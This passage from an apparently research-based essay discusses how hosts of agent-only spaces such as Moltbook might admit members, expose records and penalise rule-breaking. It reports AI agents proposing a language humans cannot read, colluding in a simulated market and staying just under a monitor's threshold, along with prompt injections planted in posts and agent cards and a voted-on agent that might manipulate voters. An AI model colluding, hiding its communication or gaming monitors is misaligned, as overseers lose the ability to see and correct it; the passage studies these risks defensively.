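That result supports letting agents into human discussions, but the host of an agent-only space needs to know what people would add. Chakraborty and colleagues also had agents continue real Reddit discussions without people. The agents were more polite than Reddit's users but repeated each other more. Their comments had an average similarity of 0.54, compared with 0.23 for people's comments. Giving the agents personas reduced their average to 0.46. Discussions on Moltbook, where agents run on different models, were more varied than the simulations but less varied than Reddit's. A host can therefore get some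 variety by mixing models, without admitting people.

An experiment in *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025) compared stories written over many rounds by networks of people, networks of AI models and mixed networks. The AI-only stories received the highest creativity ratings. They were also the most diverse on average, scoring 0.88, compared with 0.86 for mixed networks and 0.82 for people alone. But diversity fell by 0.03 in the AI-only networks and rose by 0.10 in the mixed ones, which were the most diverse by the end. In this experiment, adding people helped keep the stories varied over time but did not lead to higher creativity ratings than AI models achieved alone.

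*Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026) reports that in a word-guessing game, on average only 37% of the guesses made by AI-only groups were different words, compared with 58% in mixed groups and 86% for people working alone. The AI-only groups kept trying similar words even though their scores were low. But more variety is not always better, since random guesses would also be varied.

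*Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues, 2026) concludes that mixed groups can do better than people or machines alone, depending on the mixture. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026) suggests this is because people tend to introduce new ideas while AI models provide continuity. This explanation draws on the same story-writing experiment, so it adds little independent evidence.

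AI Village has tried both open and closed access to its agents' chat. From April to August 2025, any viewer could send the agents messages. Viewers helped agents that were stuck, but they also sent agents on random quests and sometimes trolled them. In August, the agents could not share a working link to an online form for two days, until a person found the right address, according to an AI-written summary from AI Digest.

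The team closed the chat once newer models could work without this help. Binksmith explains that the team wanted to be confident the agents' strategies were their own. People can still email the agents, though the agents often ignore the messages.

Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 joined in the same month as this change, and the agents' goals kept changing, so it was not a controlled test of human membership. A better test would give two identical groups the same goal and let viewers write to only one of them. Until someone runs that test, the Village's experience mainly suggests that human members are most useful when agents often get stuck, and that a host should review the human members' role as the models improve.

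### Giving affected people power over an agent

The roles described so far mostly belong to people who own an agent or take part in a space. Others may be affected too, such as tenants whose landlords' agents discuss rents. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes letting such people decide whether an agent gets the computing power it needs to run.

Under the proposal, each affected person receives credits to spend during a fixed period. They can put credits towards running the agent or stopping it. To calculate each side's support, the system takes the square root of each person's contribution, adds the roots and squares the total. This gives more weight to the number of people than to how much each one spends.

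In the paper's example, five supporters contribute 4 credits each, 20 in total, and one opponent contributes 36. The supporters still lead by 64, because their score is (2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2)² = 100 and the opponent's is 6² = 36.

The agent can start only if its supporters reach a minimum score and lead by a set margin. A smaller margin keeps it running, so it does not switch on and off with every small change in opinion. For example, if the margins are 50 to start and 20 to continue, a lead of 64 starts the agent, a later lead of 30 keeps it running, and a lead of 15 stops it.

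If the agent is allowed to run, a chip receives a signed licence for a limited amount of computing. More support can increase the amount, but only up to a safety limit that the vote cannot change. If independent checks find the agent unsafe, it gets no computing power, however popular it is.

The proposal is a mathematical model, and one clear weakness is its assumption that the system can verify that each voter is a different person. If the opponent in the example split the 36 credits among nine false identities, the opposing score would rise from 36 to (9 × 2)² = 324, enough to stop the agent.

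Counting people also favours large groups with little at stake over small groups with a lot to lose. If 100 people who benefit slightly contribute 1 credit each, their score is 10,000. Ten tenants who contribute 36 credits each score only 3,600, even though they contributed more than three times as much in total.

Chandra and colleagues limit their proposal to agents that affect a definable group of people, whose harm can be reversed and whose results others can verify. A town's booking agent might qualify, but an agent that could help release a dangerous virus would not. They suggest that a regulator could require the system, a cooperative could adopt it voluntarily, or an AI lab could use a simpler version internally. The system covers one agent at a time, so a host would have to adapt it for a space with thousands of them.

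The biggest unsolved problem is that the agent could manipulate the voters. It has no credits of its own, but it may talk every day to the people who do, and they will judge it partly by its past behavior. It could flatter its supporters, mislead its opponents or behave well only until it has won the vote.

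## Deciding who gets in

A host that wants an agent-only space needs to check three things about a new account: whether an agent is running it, who answers for what it does, and what that person has authorised it to do. An account can pass one check and fail another. If a thief connects an agent to a stolen account, for example, an agent is running the account, but the owner on record isn't the person directing it and never gave permission.

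Most existing tools cover only part of this. *aCAPTCHA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that passwords, login tokens and signed requests show who holds a credential, but not whether the holder is a person, a simple script or an agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) separates the other two checks, which are tying an agent to the person it acts for and limiting what it may do for them.

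### Is the account an agent?

At launch, Moltbook did not check whether its users were agents. A person could run the commands in its public instruction file as easily as an agent could. In early February 2026, Wired reporter Reece Rogers copied them and posted on the forum by hand. BGR's *New Social Media Site Showed AI Plotting The Singularity* also mentions this test. That same week, Gal Nagli of Wiz said nobody could verify whether a post came from an agent or a person posing as one, according to Fortune (2026).

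Later that month, Moltbook introduced its garbled arithmetic puzzle, a reverse CAPTCHA meant to be easy for programs and hard for people. The puzzle hides an arithmetic problem in a story about lobsters and allows a short time for the answer. In an example from *moltbook-verify*, a program that solves these puzzles automatically, a lobster's claws exert 23 and 5 newtons, and the answer is 23 × 5 = 115.

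The program's developer says people can solve the puzzle in seconds, while small models running on an owner's computer often fail. The developer has a reason to say this, since they are promoting a solver, but *No Agent's Land*, a study of hostile content on Moltbook, also notes that people can get past the puzzle by hand or with a language model. A person can paste the puzzle into a chatbot, copy back the answer and publish a post they wrote themselves.

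Xu and colleagues argue that many reverse CAPTCHAs ask for calculations that a ten-line script can do, so passing shows only that some program is at work. They designed a harder test with three rounds. In each, the test-taker reads a dense technical story, answers a question about it and sends the answer to the right web address within 15 seconds. Later stories refer back to earlier ones, so the test-taker also has to remember what it has read.

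The time limit is supposed to keep people out. The stories average 682 tokens, and a person reads about five tokens a second, so reading one takes about 136 seconds and typing a short answer takes roughly 11 more. Claude Code, the agent in the trial, typically needed 7.1 seconds per round. The researchers calculated and simulated the human times but did not test any people.

The agent stayed within the time limit in 18 of 20 sessions, but some sessions ended early because it gave wrong answers. The researchers recorded 47 rounds, so at most 15 sessions could have finished the third round. A host that used this version would turn away many real agents.

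Even a perfect test would show only that an agent was present when the account took it. An owner can have an agent pass the test and then dictate every post, and Xu and colleagues accept that they cannot exclude a person with the right tools. An account's behavior after it joins, such as the regularity of posting times that Li measured, gives some further but uncertain evidence. Reverse CAPTCHAs are useful against crude spam scripts, but a host should not rely on them to prove that agents wrote the posts.

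### Who answers for the agent?

On Moltbook, an owner claims an agent through an account on X. The claim shows that whoever controls the account wanted to be linked to the agent, but not who that person is or how many other X accounts they have.

The claim was also optional in practice. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes the link to a human as something an agent can add after registering, and by June only 7.1% of registered agents had a confirmed owner. If an agent without one caused trouble, the host could close its account but might have nobody to hold responsible.

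Once an agent has joined, its secret key is the only sign that a request comes from it. In January 2026, Wiz's researchers were able to read the secret keys of all 1.5 million agents on Moltbook within minutes. An outsider could have used those keys to post and send messages as any of the agents. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* explains that the code Moltbook sent to every visitor's browser included a key to the site's database. Publishing such a key can be safe if the database limits what each visitor may see, but Moltbook had not set any limits.

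The researchers also found that they could rewrite existing posts, and changed one to prove it. An attacker could have used the same flaw to put a prompt injection into a popular post that thousands of agents would read. 404 Media's *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent* reported the problem on 31 January, the day Wiz contacted Moltbook. Moltbook finished fixing the flaws about three hours after Wiz's first message.

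Okta's *Agents run amok* gives the example of someone taking over a well-known agent to promote a fraudulent cryptocurrency. The owner claim would then have pointed to the victim. A host can reduce this risk by storing only a scrambled form of each key, as careful websites do with passwords, so that a stolen copy of the database contains no working keys. Scrambling the keys would not have protected the posts, which needed limits on who could edit them.

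### One owner, many agents

The exposed database held 1.5 million agents belonging to about 17,000 owners, an average of 88 each. The typical owner probably had fewer. If the total includes all of Nagli's million accounts, the remaining agents average about 29 per owner.

Suppose one owner ran 50,000 of the 1.5 million agents. If each agent had one vote, that owner would hold 3.3% of the votes. Giving each owner one vote instead would cut that share by a factor of more than 500, to 1 in 17,000, or 0.006%.

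The improvement holds only if the host can tell owners apart. To get back to 3.3% under the second system, the same person would need to pass as 586 owners. If an owner is just an account on X, that means 586 X accounts. Getting them takes much more work than running a loop to register agents, but a determined spammer could easily do it.

The computer scientist John Douceur wrote the best-known analysis of this problem. *Identity Amortization* (2026) summarises his result: without a central authority, a system spread over many computers cannot in general stop one party from presenting many identities. How serious this is depends on the kind of space. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes systems in which one organisation governs every agent, systems in which several organisations agree on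 rules, and open environments with no governing authority. A company's work channel belongs to the first group, so the company can keep a list of its agents, while an open forum has to choose among imperfect methods.

| Way in | What an honest newcomer needs | How one party can still run many accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Open entry | Nothing | Register them |
| One vote per owner | A confirmed owner | Buy, borrow or invent owners |
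| Fee or deposit | Money | Pay, if the influence is worth more |
| Rate limit | Patience | Spread the activity over more accounts |
| Invitation | A member who will vouch | Win over a few members, then invite the rest |
| Signed identity | A key that the host recognises | Sign many identities with one key, or create more keys |

A very small fee does little to control who gets in. ERC-8004 is a public register of agents on several blockchains, where anyone can add an agent by paying a transaction fee. It gained more than 170,000 agents between late January and mid-May 2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that only 3% to 15% of the agents, depending on the blockchain, had a valid description and at least one working address. On Ethereum, 1% of the digital wallets owned 58.5% of the agents.

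The register also lets customers rate agents. Owners are barred from rating their own agents, but they can get around this by opening another wallet. Faking or ruining a reputation typically cost 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains. Xiong and colleagues flagged between 59% and 91% of reviewers as probable Sybil accounts. After they removed those reviewers' ratings on a blockchain called Base, 87% of the rated agents had no valid ratings left.

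A $1 fee per account would raise the cost of 50,000 agents to $50,000. That is probably too much to pay to win votes on a forum, though a dishonest seller in a busy market might pay part of it for good ratings. A refundable deposit would cost honest members less, but the host has to keep it for as long as the account can vote. If the host returned the money after a month and left the account active, the same dollar could pay for 12 accounts a year.

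Rate limits on individual agents don't restrain an owner who runs many of them. Moltbook allows each agent 50 comments a day, so an owner with 50,000 agents could post 2.5 million. A limit of 50 for each owner would prevent this, but the host would have to know who the owners are. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a proposal for knowledge bases that agents write together, warns that making new accounts wait before they gain influence does little to stop anyone patient. It recommends limiting how fast accounts can be created, charging their operators and looking for suspicious patterns.

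Invitation relies on real members seldom vouching for false accounts, which are easy to create. A host can start with a few members it trusts and let trust spread from them to the agents they vouch for, and so on. If someone creates 50,000 false agents but persuades only ten real members to vouch for any of them, little trust can reach the false agents, however much they vouch for each other. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) cites a proof that false accounts can always be used to cheat a scoring system that treats all members alike, but not some systems that start from particular members.

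The same work notes that attackers can beat these methods at the edge of a network, where real members also have few links. A newcomer with one invitation looks much like a false account with one. These methods also suit Moltbook poorly, because its agents rarely answer each other and their links are therefore weak evidence of trust. A host would do better to ask owners, rather than agents, to vouch for newcomers, since a stranger might talk an agent into vouching.

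### What a signed agent card proves

Agent cards, the files agents publish so that others can find and contact them, offer a more formal kind of identity. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains how a publisher signs one. The publisher's software first puts the card's contents in a fixed order and removes unnecessary spaces, so the same contents always produce the same text. It then computes a signature from this text with a private key. Anyone who fetches the card can repeat the first step and check the signature with the matching public key.

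Signing an agent's card protects against an attacker who copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address where the agent receives messages. The altered text no longer matches the signature, so the check fails. AG2's *Card Signing* explains that a secure web connection protects the card only on its way from the server, while a signature still works after someone has stored the card or passed it on through a directory.

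A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key signed the card and that nobody has changed it since, but the reader must already know whose key it is. An attacker can sign a false card with their own key, and Ghumare advises readers to decide separately whether they trust the organisation behind the key.

Signing and checking are both optional, so many cards may have no signature. Once a developer switches checking on, AG2, a toolkit for building agents, rejects unsigned cards, because an attacker could otherwise avoid the check by deleting the signature.

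A signature also does not show that the card's contents are true. Xu and colleagues note that publishers describe their agents' abilities themselves, and someone could publish a card for an agent that doesn't exist. Ghumare warns that a card's description can contain a prompt injection, which signing the card would not remove.

The owner may also replace the model after signing. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) propose detecting such a swap by combining a fingerprint of the model, a record of how the agent normally behaves, a cryptographic key and a time-limited permission from a person. This would be hard to apply to many agents on Moltbook, because their owners rent a model from a company and have no copy to fingerprint. An ordinary update could also change an agent's behaviour enough to look like a swap.

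Most importantly for admission, a card doesn't prove that the owner still wants the agent to act. Suppose a small business signs a card for its buying agent in March and withdraws the agent's permission to buy in June. The signature is still valid in July because nobody has altered the card. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) adds that an agent's request to another agent carries login credentials, but not the legal terms under which the requesting agent is acting or any reference to them that the other side could verify.

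### What has the owner authorised?

*Delegation Rights* (2026) argues that an agent may act in someone's account only while the account holder authorises it. The permission should specify the task, the data the agent may see and how long access lasts. Withdrawing permission should cancel the agent's credentials and stop any action still in progress.

A single Moltbook key lets an agent post, vote and send private messages, and it works until someone replaces it. An owner who wants an agent to post but never vote can only write that in the agent's instructions and hope that it obeys. A host could instead issue separate permissions for posting, voting and messaging, and refuse any request that the owner has not allowed.

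*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) proposes extending a common standard for logging in to websites so that an agent can present a token naming whoever most recently gave it authority. The token should also state the purpose of that authority and may list limits, such as a deadline or restricted actions. Since the limits are optional, a host would need to reject tokens without any.

Tokens that expire quickly make it easier to withdraw permission. If a token lasts 15 minutes, an agent can continue for at most 15 minutes after its owner withdraws permission. With a 30-day token, the host has to check with the issuer before each important action that the permission still holds. But short tokens need frequent renewal, so an agent could be locked out whenever the issuer's service goes down.

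Under the A2A protocol, an agent can pause a task to ask for approval. Ghumare stresses that the pause itself authorises nothing, and that an agent should not assume one approval covers later messages about the same task. If the request passes through several agents, the approval should travel by a separate route, because otherwise every agent along the way could read and reuse it.

Permission becomes harder to trace when agents create other agents. *A2A Trust* (2026), a draft proposal submitted to the IETF, which develops internet standards, says no current standard lets a website verify that an agent created by another agent is legitimate and has not gained extra powers. A different problem arises when two colleagues have authorised the same agent and one leaves the company, because the agent should then keep only the powers that the remaining colleague gave it. *Rethinking Access Control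 for AI Agents* describes one system, VERA, that lets a shared agent keep its access as long as at least one independent chain of permission is still valid.

### Privacy and small developers

The forum 1F916, where people can also post by hand, uses none of the three checks. Under its published rules, any agent can join. The host issues the agent a secret key without asking for an email address or an owner, and treats whoever holds that key as the member.

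1F916 protects owners well, since the host cannot leak names it never collected. Moltbook's exposed database, by contrast, contained 35,000 email addresses and private messages in which agents had shared passwords to other services. A hobbyist can also easily join 1F916 with any model on any computer.

The drawback is that nobody is accountable for a member's conduct. If someone steals a key, the host has no record that would help it tell the victim from the thief. 1F916 limits each member to one post, 20 comments and 50 votes a day, but its rules don't limit how many keys a person may hold. Someone with 1,000 keys could cast 50,000 votes a day. A human whom the rules call the landlord could use a veto to step in, but would have to guess which keys belonged to the same person. This may be acceptable on a small forum where votes matter little, but much less so in a market where votes decide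 which seller customers choose.

On BeWorld-U, a forum that people and agents share, everything an agent posts remains attributed to the human account that authorised it, according to El, one of the forum's founders. The host can then act against one person instead of closing accounts one by one. But an owner whose agent discusses an illness or a dispute with an employer may not want their name on the post.

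A host can hold owners largely accountable without publishing or even knowing their names. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* describes earlier work by Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick on pseudonyms that are free but cannot be replaced. If this were applied to agents, a trusted issuer would check that each owner is a real person and give them exactly one pseudonym for each space. The host could count owners and ban one permanently, but only the issuer would know who they were.

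The weak point is the issuer, which could suffer a leak, refuse people unfairly or charge high fees. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) treats dependence on a single issuer as an unsolved problem. It also explains that checking the agents would not be enough, because methods that prove someone is a unique human do not work for software, which anyone can copy almost effortlessly. Several competing issuers would reduce the danger, but they would have to cooperate to stop one person from getting a pseudonym from each.

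Some privacy tools can also weaken accountability. IETF's *Agent-SD-JWT* (2026), another draft proposal, describes agent cards that reveal only selected details and that others cannot link across settings. An agent could prove that it has a confirmed owner without naming the owner. But if nobody can link its visits to the same forum, a banned owner can return. The host needs to recognise repeat visitors to its own space, even if nobody can link their visits across different spaces.

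Strict checks tend to be hardest on small developers. A company with thousands of customers can easily pay a $100 fee, run a fast model and have an established firm vouch for it, while a student with one agent may be unable to do any of these. Moltbook's puzzle has a similar bias if it stops small models more reliably than it stops people. A host could relax a speed test by allowing a minute instead of 15 seconds, since any limit between 16 and 89 seconds separated agents from people fairly well in Xu and colleagues' simulation.

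A host can also match its checks to what an agent is trying to do. Reading a public forum could require no check, and posting a few times a day could require only a free key. The host could ask for a confirmed owner before an agent first votes, and for proof of current permission before it spends money. The student could then join on the first day, and a spammer with 50,000 free keys could not vote with them, though the host would still have to deal with the spammer's posts.

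## Deciding what people can see

Once agents have joined, the host has to decide who may read what they write. People with access to a record may still not understand it. Even on a completely public forum, agents can write faster than anyone can read, or in a style that makes sense only to regular members.

In Moltbook's first 12 days, agents wrote about 2.2 million comments, and the typical wait for a post's first comment was 34 seconds, according to Brach and colleagues. A moderator who checked each post a minute after it appeared would usually be too late to stop other agents from reading it.

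People can also misunderstand a record that is short enough to read. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents spent a week buying and selling the belongings of 69 employees. The company ran four versions of the market at once, and only one led to real exchanges. In two versions, each employee had an even chance of getting a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, sellers with Opus received $2.68 more on average and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less; the median price was $12. A broken bicycle sold for $65 when the seller had Opus and $38 when the seller had Haiku.

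Employees could watch one of these mixed markets on Slack, and they later saw the results of all four markets. Yet they rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair, and 11 of the 28 who had a different model in each mixed market preferred the results they got with Haiku. They did not know which model had represented them. The participants were volunteers from one company, so other people might be more suspicious. Still, a market could probably help owners more by showing them what similar items sold for than by giving them every message.

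### Who can read which records

A host can combine several kinds of access, for instance by publishing forum posts but keeping negotiations private.

| Access | Who gains | Who loses privacy | What harm can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully public posts | Researchers, journalists and anyone affected | Owners whose agents reveal personal details | Harm that nobody has time to find |
| Private messages between agents | Owners with confidential business | Few people, unless the messages leak | Scams, attacks and secret agreements |
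| Records open to owners only | Owners who want to check their agents | The owner on the other side | Deals that suit both owners but hurt others |
| Records open to auditors | People who cannot see the record themselves | Owners, but only to the auditor | Anything the auditor does not look for |
| Delayed publication | Owners, who have time to remove secrets | Owners who miss a secret before the deadline | Harm that is over before publication |
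| Summaries | Readers with little time | Few people, if the summary covers a large group | Rare events and anything the summary omits |

In the example of two landlords whose agents discuss rents, letting the agents' owners read the discussion would not help the tenants. An auditor could act for the tenants, but letting the auditor read everything would also expose legitimate business.

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) suggests limiting how many records an outsider sees and in how much detail. The auditor could start with summary data, such as how often the landlords' agents exchange messages and whether their rents then rise together. Such a pattern would justify asking for particular messages but would not prove an agreement, since higher heating costs could also explain it. The US regulator for futures markets already collects the identities of traders above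 a certain volume. A host could similarly identify the largest traders to the auditor and let small buyers stay anonymous.

Another option is to have software check messages as they pass and store nothing. This protects owners if someone later breaks into the site, but the software can catch only what it recognises immediately. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent that screens and interviews job applicants and decides whom to hire. Any bias might become clear only after hundreds of decisions, so an investigator would need records going back months or years.

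Delayed publication is most useful when a secret loses its value quickly. A one-hour delay may give software enough time to find a password in a forum post, but a negotiation might need to stay private until the sale is complete. Any delay also gives a fraudster more time before outsiders can warn others.

Summaries work well for the general mood of a forum but poorly for rare events. Brach and colleagues classed two-thirds of Moltbook's posts as neutral, and anger was the main emotion in only 63 of about 232,000 posts. The researchers also found seven strings that looked like recovery phrases for cryptocurrency wallets. A summary could accurately describe the forum as calm and leave these out, although an owner whose agent had posted one would need to know about it more than anything else.

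### Private channels

On Moltbook, an agent can request a private conversation, but the other agent's owner must approve it, according to MCPBundles' *Moltbook Dm Send Request*. Approval helps keep strangers out, but the owner gives it without knowing what the agents will say later. Other members also cannot warn the agent if a private message contains a prompt injection.

Weak security on the host's side can also expose private messages. Fortune reported that Gal Nagli of Wiz gained access to some of Moltbook's. A host that keeps copies of messages can investigate complaints, but the copies can leak. If it deletes them after 30 days, a leak exposes at most a month of messages, but a victim who notices a fraud in the sixth week has no evidence on the site. The host could keep messages about payments for longer.

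Some agents may want privacy from people in general. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* reports that after one agent complained on the forum that "the humans are screenshotting us", others proposed a language that people could not read. However, many of the most popular posts on X about Moltbook were fake.

### What plain language costs

When agents avoid ordinary language, it is usually to save computation. The sending agent's model has to produce a message one token at a time, and the receiving agent's model then has to process all of it. *Beyond tokens* (2026) calls this the "language bottleneck". A shorter message reduces the work for both models.

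Messages between agents could be much shorter if people didn't need to read them. In *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026) had models rewrite documents in a compact form meant only for other models. The compact texts kept 99.5% of the meaning at 27.9% of the original length. University students answered questions about them less accurately than about the originals, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro still did well.

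Agents can also exchange numbers from inside their models instead of words. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025) reports that this cut communication delays between two agents by a factor of up to 24. But such methods often need access to the inside of the models, as Zhu and colleagues point out, and an agent's owner who rents the model from a company usually doesn't have it.

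Agents from different organisations may save much less. *Protocol Compression Changes Which Party Pays* (Lee, 2026) tested pairs of agents that negotiated the five terms of a purchase. Some pairs used English throughout, while others first tried to agree on a shorter notation. In the main test, with small models from OpenAI and Google, the agents agreed on a notation in 121 of 135 negotiations but completed only nine deals. At most 90 deals were possible, because a third of the tasks had no deal that both sides could accept.

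The negotiations that used a notation cost about half as much as those in English, mainly because they ended sooner. They averaged 10.8 turns instead of 17.6, so the cost per turn was only about 16% lower. Lee calculates that a conversation would need to last 20 to 70 turns to recover the cost of agreeing on a notation, and none of the English negotiations lasted that long.

The two sides do not necessarily share the savings either. When a Claude model negotiated with a Qwen model, one side saved about 20% and the other saved nothing. Under different assumptions about how much earlier text each side could reuse cheaply, the side that had saved nothing paid 7% more than it would have in English. This is partly because models split text into tokens differently. For the same set of messages, the compact versions used 5.6% more tokens than English with Anthropic's model and 9.5% fewer with DeepSeek's.

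A rule requiring plain language would therefore probably cost independent traders little. A whole English negotiation in Lee's main test cost less than one US cent, though stronger models would cost more. Owners can also save in other ways. Lee cites earlier work in which reusing stored text cut agents' costs by 41% to 80%. Lee also cites a system called Agora, which cut costs about fivefold, mainly by handing repeated exchanges to ordinary programs. People can still read those exchanges if the host publishes the format the programs use.

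The rule would be a greater disadvantage to a company that controls both agents and can connect their models directly. The company would give up faster communication so that its staff could read the messages, and the lost speed could be important in a task with thousands of messages.

### How a translator could mislead

Clark proposes translation agents that would explain what other agents write. Clark expects these "emissaries" to act for people in agents' spaces too, much as a model that translates speech can also produce it. To explain a conversation, a translator may have to read earlier discussions that the conversation refers to.

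A translator may misread what other agents write. Zhu and colleagues tested how well models understood each other's compact texts. A DeepSeek model answered 94% of questions correctly from the original documents and 90% from compact versions by GPT-5.4, but only 70% from compact versions by a Kimi model. A translator that misread texts in this way could still write a fluent, confident report.

A translator could also leave out something important because it seems routine to an agent, or follow a hidden instruction to report that nothing happened. Letting the translator read but not post would limit the damage if other agents swayed it, as Clark fears, but it could still mislead its owner.

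A host could test translators on conversations whose meaning it already knows, including some with a hidden instruction. It could also require a translator to link each claim in its report to the message it is based on. The owner could then check a few claims at random if the conversation was in ordinary language, but would need a second translator if it was in an unreadable code. Requiring agents to use plain language therefore makes translators much easier to check.

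Even when agents write in plain language, people may be unable to tell how a text will affect the agents that read it. In a short story that Clark published with the essay, articles on subjects such as elevator design look ordinary to people but change the behavior of agents that read them. Real prompt injections already work in plain English, and a person who reads one may not know which agents will obey it.

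### When public posts become training data

Openness also has a drawback, because AI developers collect public text to train new models. The full results of *The Moltbook Files* give an idea of how serious this drawback might be. Brach and colleagues trained a Qwen model on Moltbook posts and, for comparison, on an equal number of Reddit posts.

The researchers trained the model at three strengths. At higher strengths, training could change more of the model and went through the posts up to three times. They measured truthfulness as the share of correct answers on TruthfulQA. For alignment, they had another model, DeepSeek-3.2, score answers to open questions from 1 to 100, with higher scores for better behaviour.

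| Training | Truthfulness after Moltbook | Truthfulness after Reddit | Alignment after Moltbook | Alignment after Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.6% | 36.6% | 93.1 | 93.1 |
| Light | 23.1% | 20.9% | 90.6 | 92.5 |
| Medium | 21.2% | 21.3% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Strong | 18.7% | 21.4% | 92.5 | 86.9 |

Most of the loss in truthfulness came with light training, whether the posts were from Moltbook or Reddit. Alignment was lowest after medium training, where the margins of error were about 15 points for Moltbook and 17 for Reddit. Strong training on Moltbook left alignment almost unchanged. These scores don't support the consistent decline in alignment that Brach and colleagues describe after training on Moltbook.

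The experiment used only one base model, one judge and one test of truthfulness. It suggests that unfiltered posts by agents are about as bad for a model as unfiltered posts by people, so the risk to future models is a weak reason to close an agent forum.

Leaked secrets are a stronger reason for caution. Besides the wallet phrases, the researchers found 140 strings that looked like passwords and 48 that looked like API keys. Pattern-matching software can miss real secrets and flag harmless strings, so the true numbers could be higher or lower. Links in Moltbook posts most often pointed to Moltbook itself, so programs that collect training data could follow them to more of its pages. Brach and colleagues recommend that developers check for both problems before training on such data.

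A host can search for secrets before publishing a post, but it cannot take back a post that others have already copied. Brach and colleagues masked the secrets they found before releasing their copy of Moltbook's posts, but they kept usernames and warn that the copy may not be fully anonymous. They promise to act on removal requests within 30 days by changing the next version. Other people who have collected the posts may not accept removal requests at all.

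### Labels that travel with the text

Developers can leave agents' posts out of their training data only if they can recognise them. They can identify posts on an agent-only forum by the web address, but once someone pastes a post into a blog or an email, nothing in the text shows where it came from.

A host could add a visible line to each post, but anyone copying the post can delete it. A watermark, a pattern in the output that software can detect, is less obvious, but Chan and colleagues note that people may be able to remove it easily. The host could also publish a signed record of every post, so anyone could check whether a passage had appeared there. An exact match would be good evidence that it had, but changing one word could prevent a match, so the lack of one would prove little.

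Labels are therefore most useful among people who want to be accurate. A developer can use them to filter training data, and a journalist can follow a permanent link to check whether a screenshot shows a real post. Such links would have helped people identify the fake Moltbook posts on X. Labels do little to stop someone who passes off an agent's text as their own.

### Identifiers and activity logs

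In 2024, Chan and colleagues set out ways to make agents' actions visible beyond any single forum. With an agent identifier, a website or another agent could tell that it was dealing with an AI system, and perhaps which one. The identifier could come with an "agent card" listing details such as the underlying model, the agent's permissions and the people responsible for it. An activity log would record what the agent received and did, so that investigators could trace a harmful action.

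Agents are in some ways easier to monitor than people. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers can design agents to record their own activities automatically and in detail, but adds that agents act too fast and at too large a scale for traditional monitoring.

By 2026 developers had adopted these ideas only in part. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined the public documentation of 30 widely used agents as it stood at the end of 2025. For 21 of them, it found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI. Seven published stable technical identifiers that websites could use to recognise them, while six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests, which lets a website verify where they came from. Three agents supported watermarks on the media they generated.

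Logs were somewhat more common. Ten agents gave a detailed record of their actions along with their visible reasoning, and six gave a summary of their reasoning. Another 12 offered no way to monitor use, or only a notice when the user reached a limit. The researchers did not test the agents, and only four developers sent substantive comments, so some agents may have undocumented features. Even a detailed record usually goes to the agent's user, so the host of a space or the other agent's owner may never see it.

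A host can log what every member does in its space, including agents that run on an owner's private hardware, but it can't log what they do elsewhere. Suppose an agent reads a prompt injection on a forum and then emails its owner's files to a stranger. The forum's log would contain the post and the time the agent fetched it, but only the owner's log would contain the email. If both logs used the same identifier for that visit, an investigator could connect the post to the email without reading everything else the agent had done.

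## Choosing rules, rewards and enforcement

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a written ban is enough to stop agents from colluding. In a simulated market, two agents ran rival firms that could each make the same two products. Every round, the agents chose how much of each to make, and prices fell as total output rose. They could not message each other but saw past prices, quantities and profits. They could still collude by dividing the market, each concentrating on one product and leaving the other to its rival.

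The researchers ran the market 90 times under each of three regimes. In the first, the agents only had to maximise profit. In the second, their instructions also banned collusion. In the third, a program checked the market for signs of collusion and penalised firms under a public set of rules. Each round, it also sent both agents their current status and explained how a penalised firm could recover.

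Severe collusion occurred in 45 of the 90 runs without rules (50%), 40 of the 90 with the ban (44.4%) and 5 of the 90 with penalties (5.6%). When GPT-5 Mini ran both firms, it colluded more with the ban than without it. Penalties reduced average collusion in all six combinations of models.

A firm first received a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% and finally 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. In the worst case, the program suspended the firm from the market for several rounds. After two rounds of improvement, a firm earned a credit it could use to lower its fine by one level.

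The agents did not always obey these rules. The program had to enforce them in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. A host that publishes penalties should therefore expect to impose them often, at least at first.

One weakness of the experiment is that the program checked for collusion partly with measures that the researchers also used to score it. One of these was the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the firms' squared market shares. The index is 0.5 (0.5² + 0.5²) when two firms split sales equally and 1 when there is a monopoly. A firm could recover its good standing only if the index was 0.65 or lower, but in a market with two firms that still allows one of them a 77% share. Agents that work out such a threshold can stay just below it, a risk that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge. The main comparison also doesn't separate the effect of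 the fines from that of the notices, which reminded the agents every round that the program was monitoring them.

### How large a penalty has to be

Breaking a rule stops being profitable when the expected penalty is at least as large as the gain. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues write this condition as

pS ≥ Δπ

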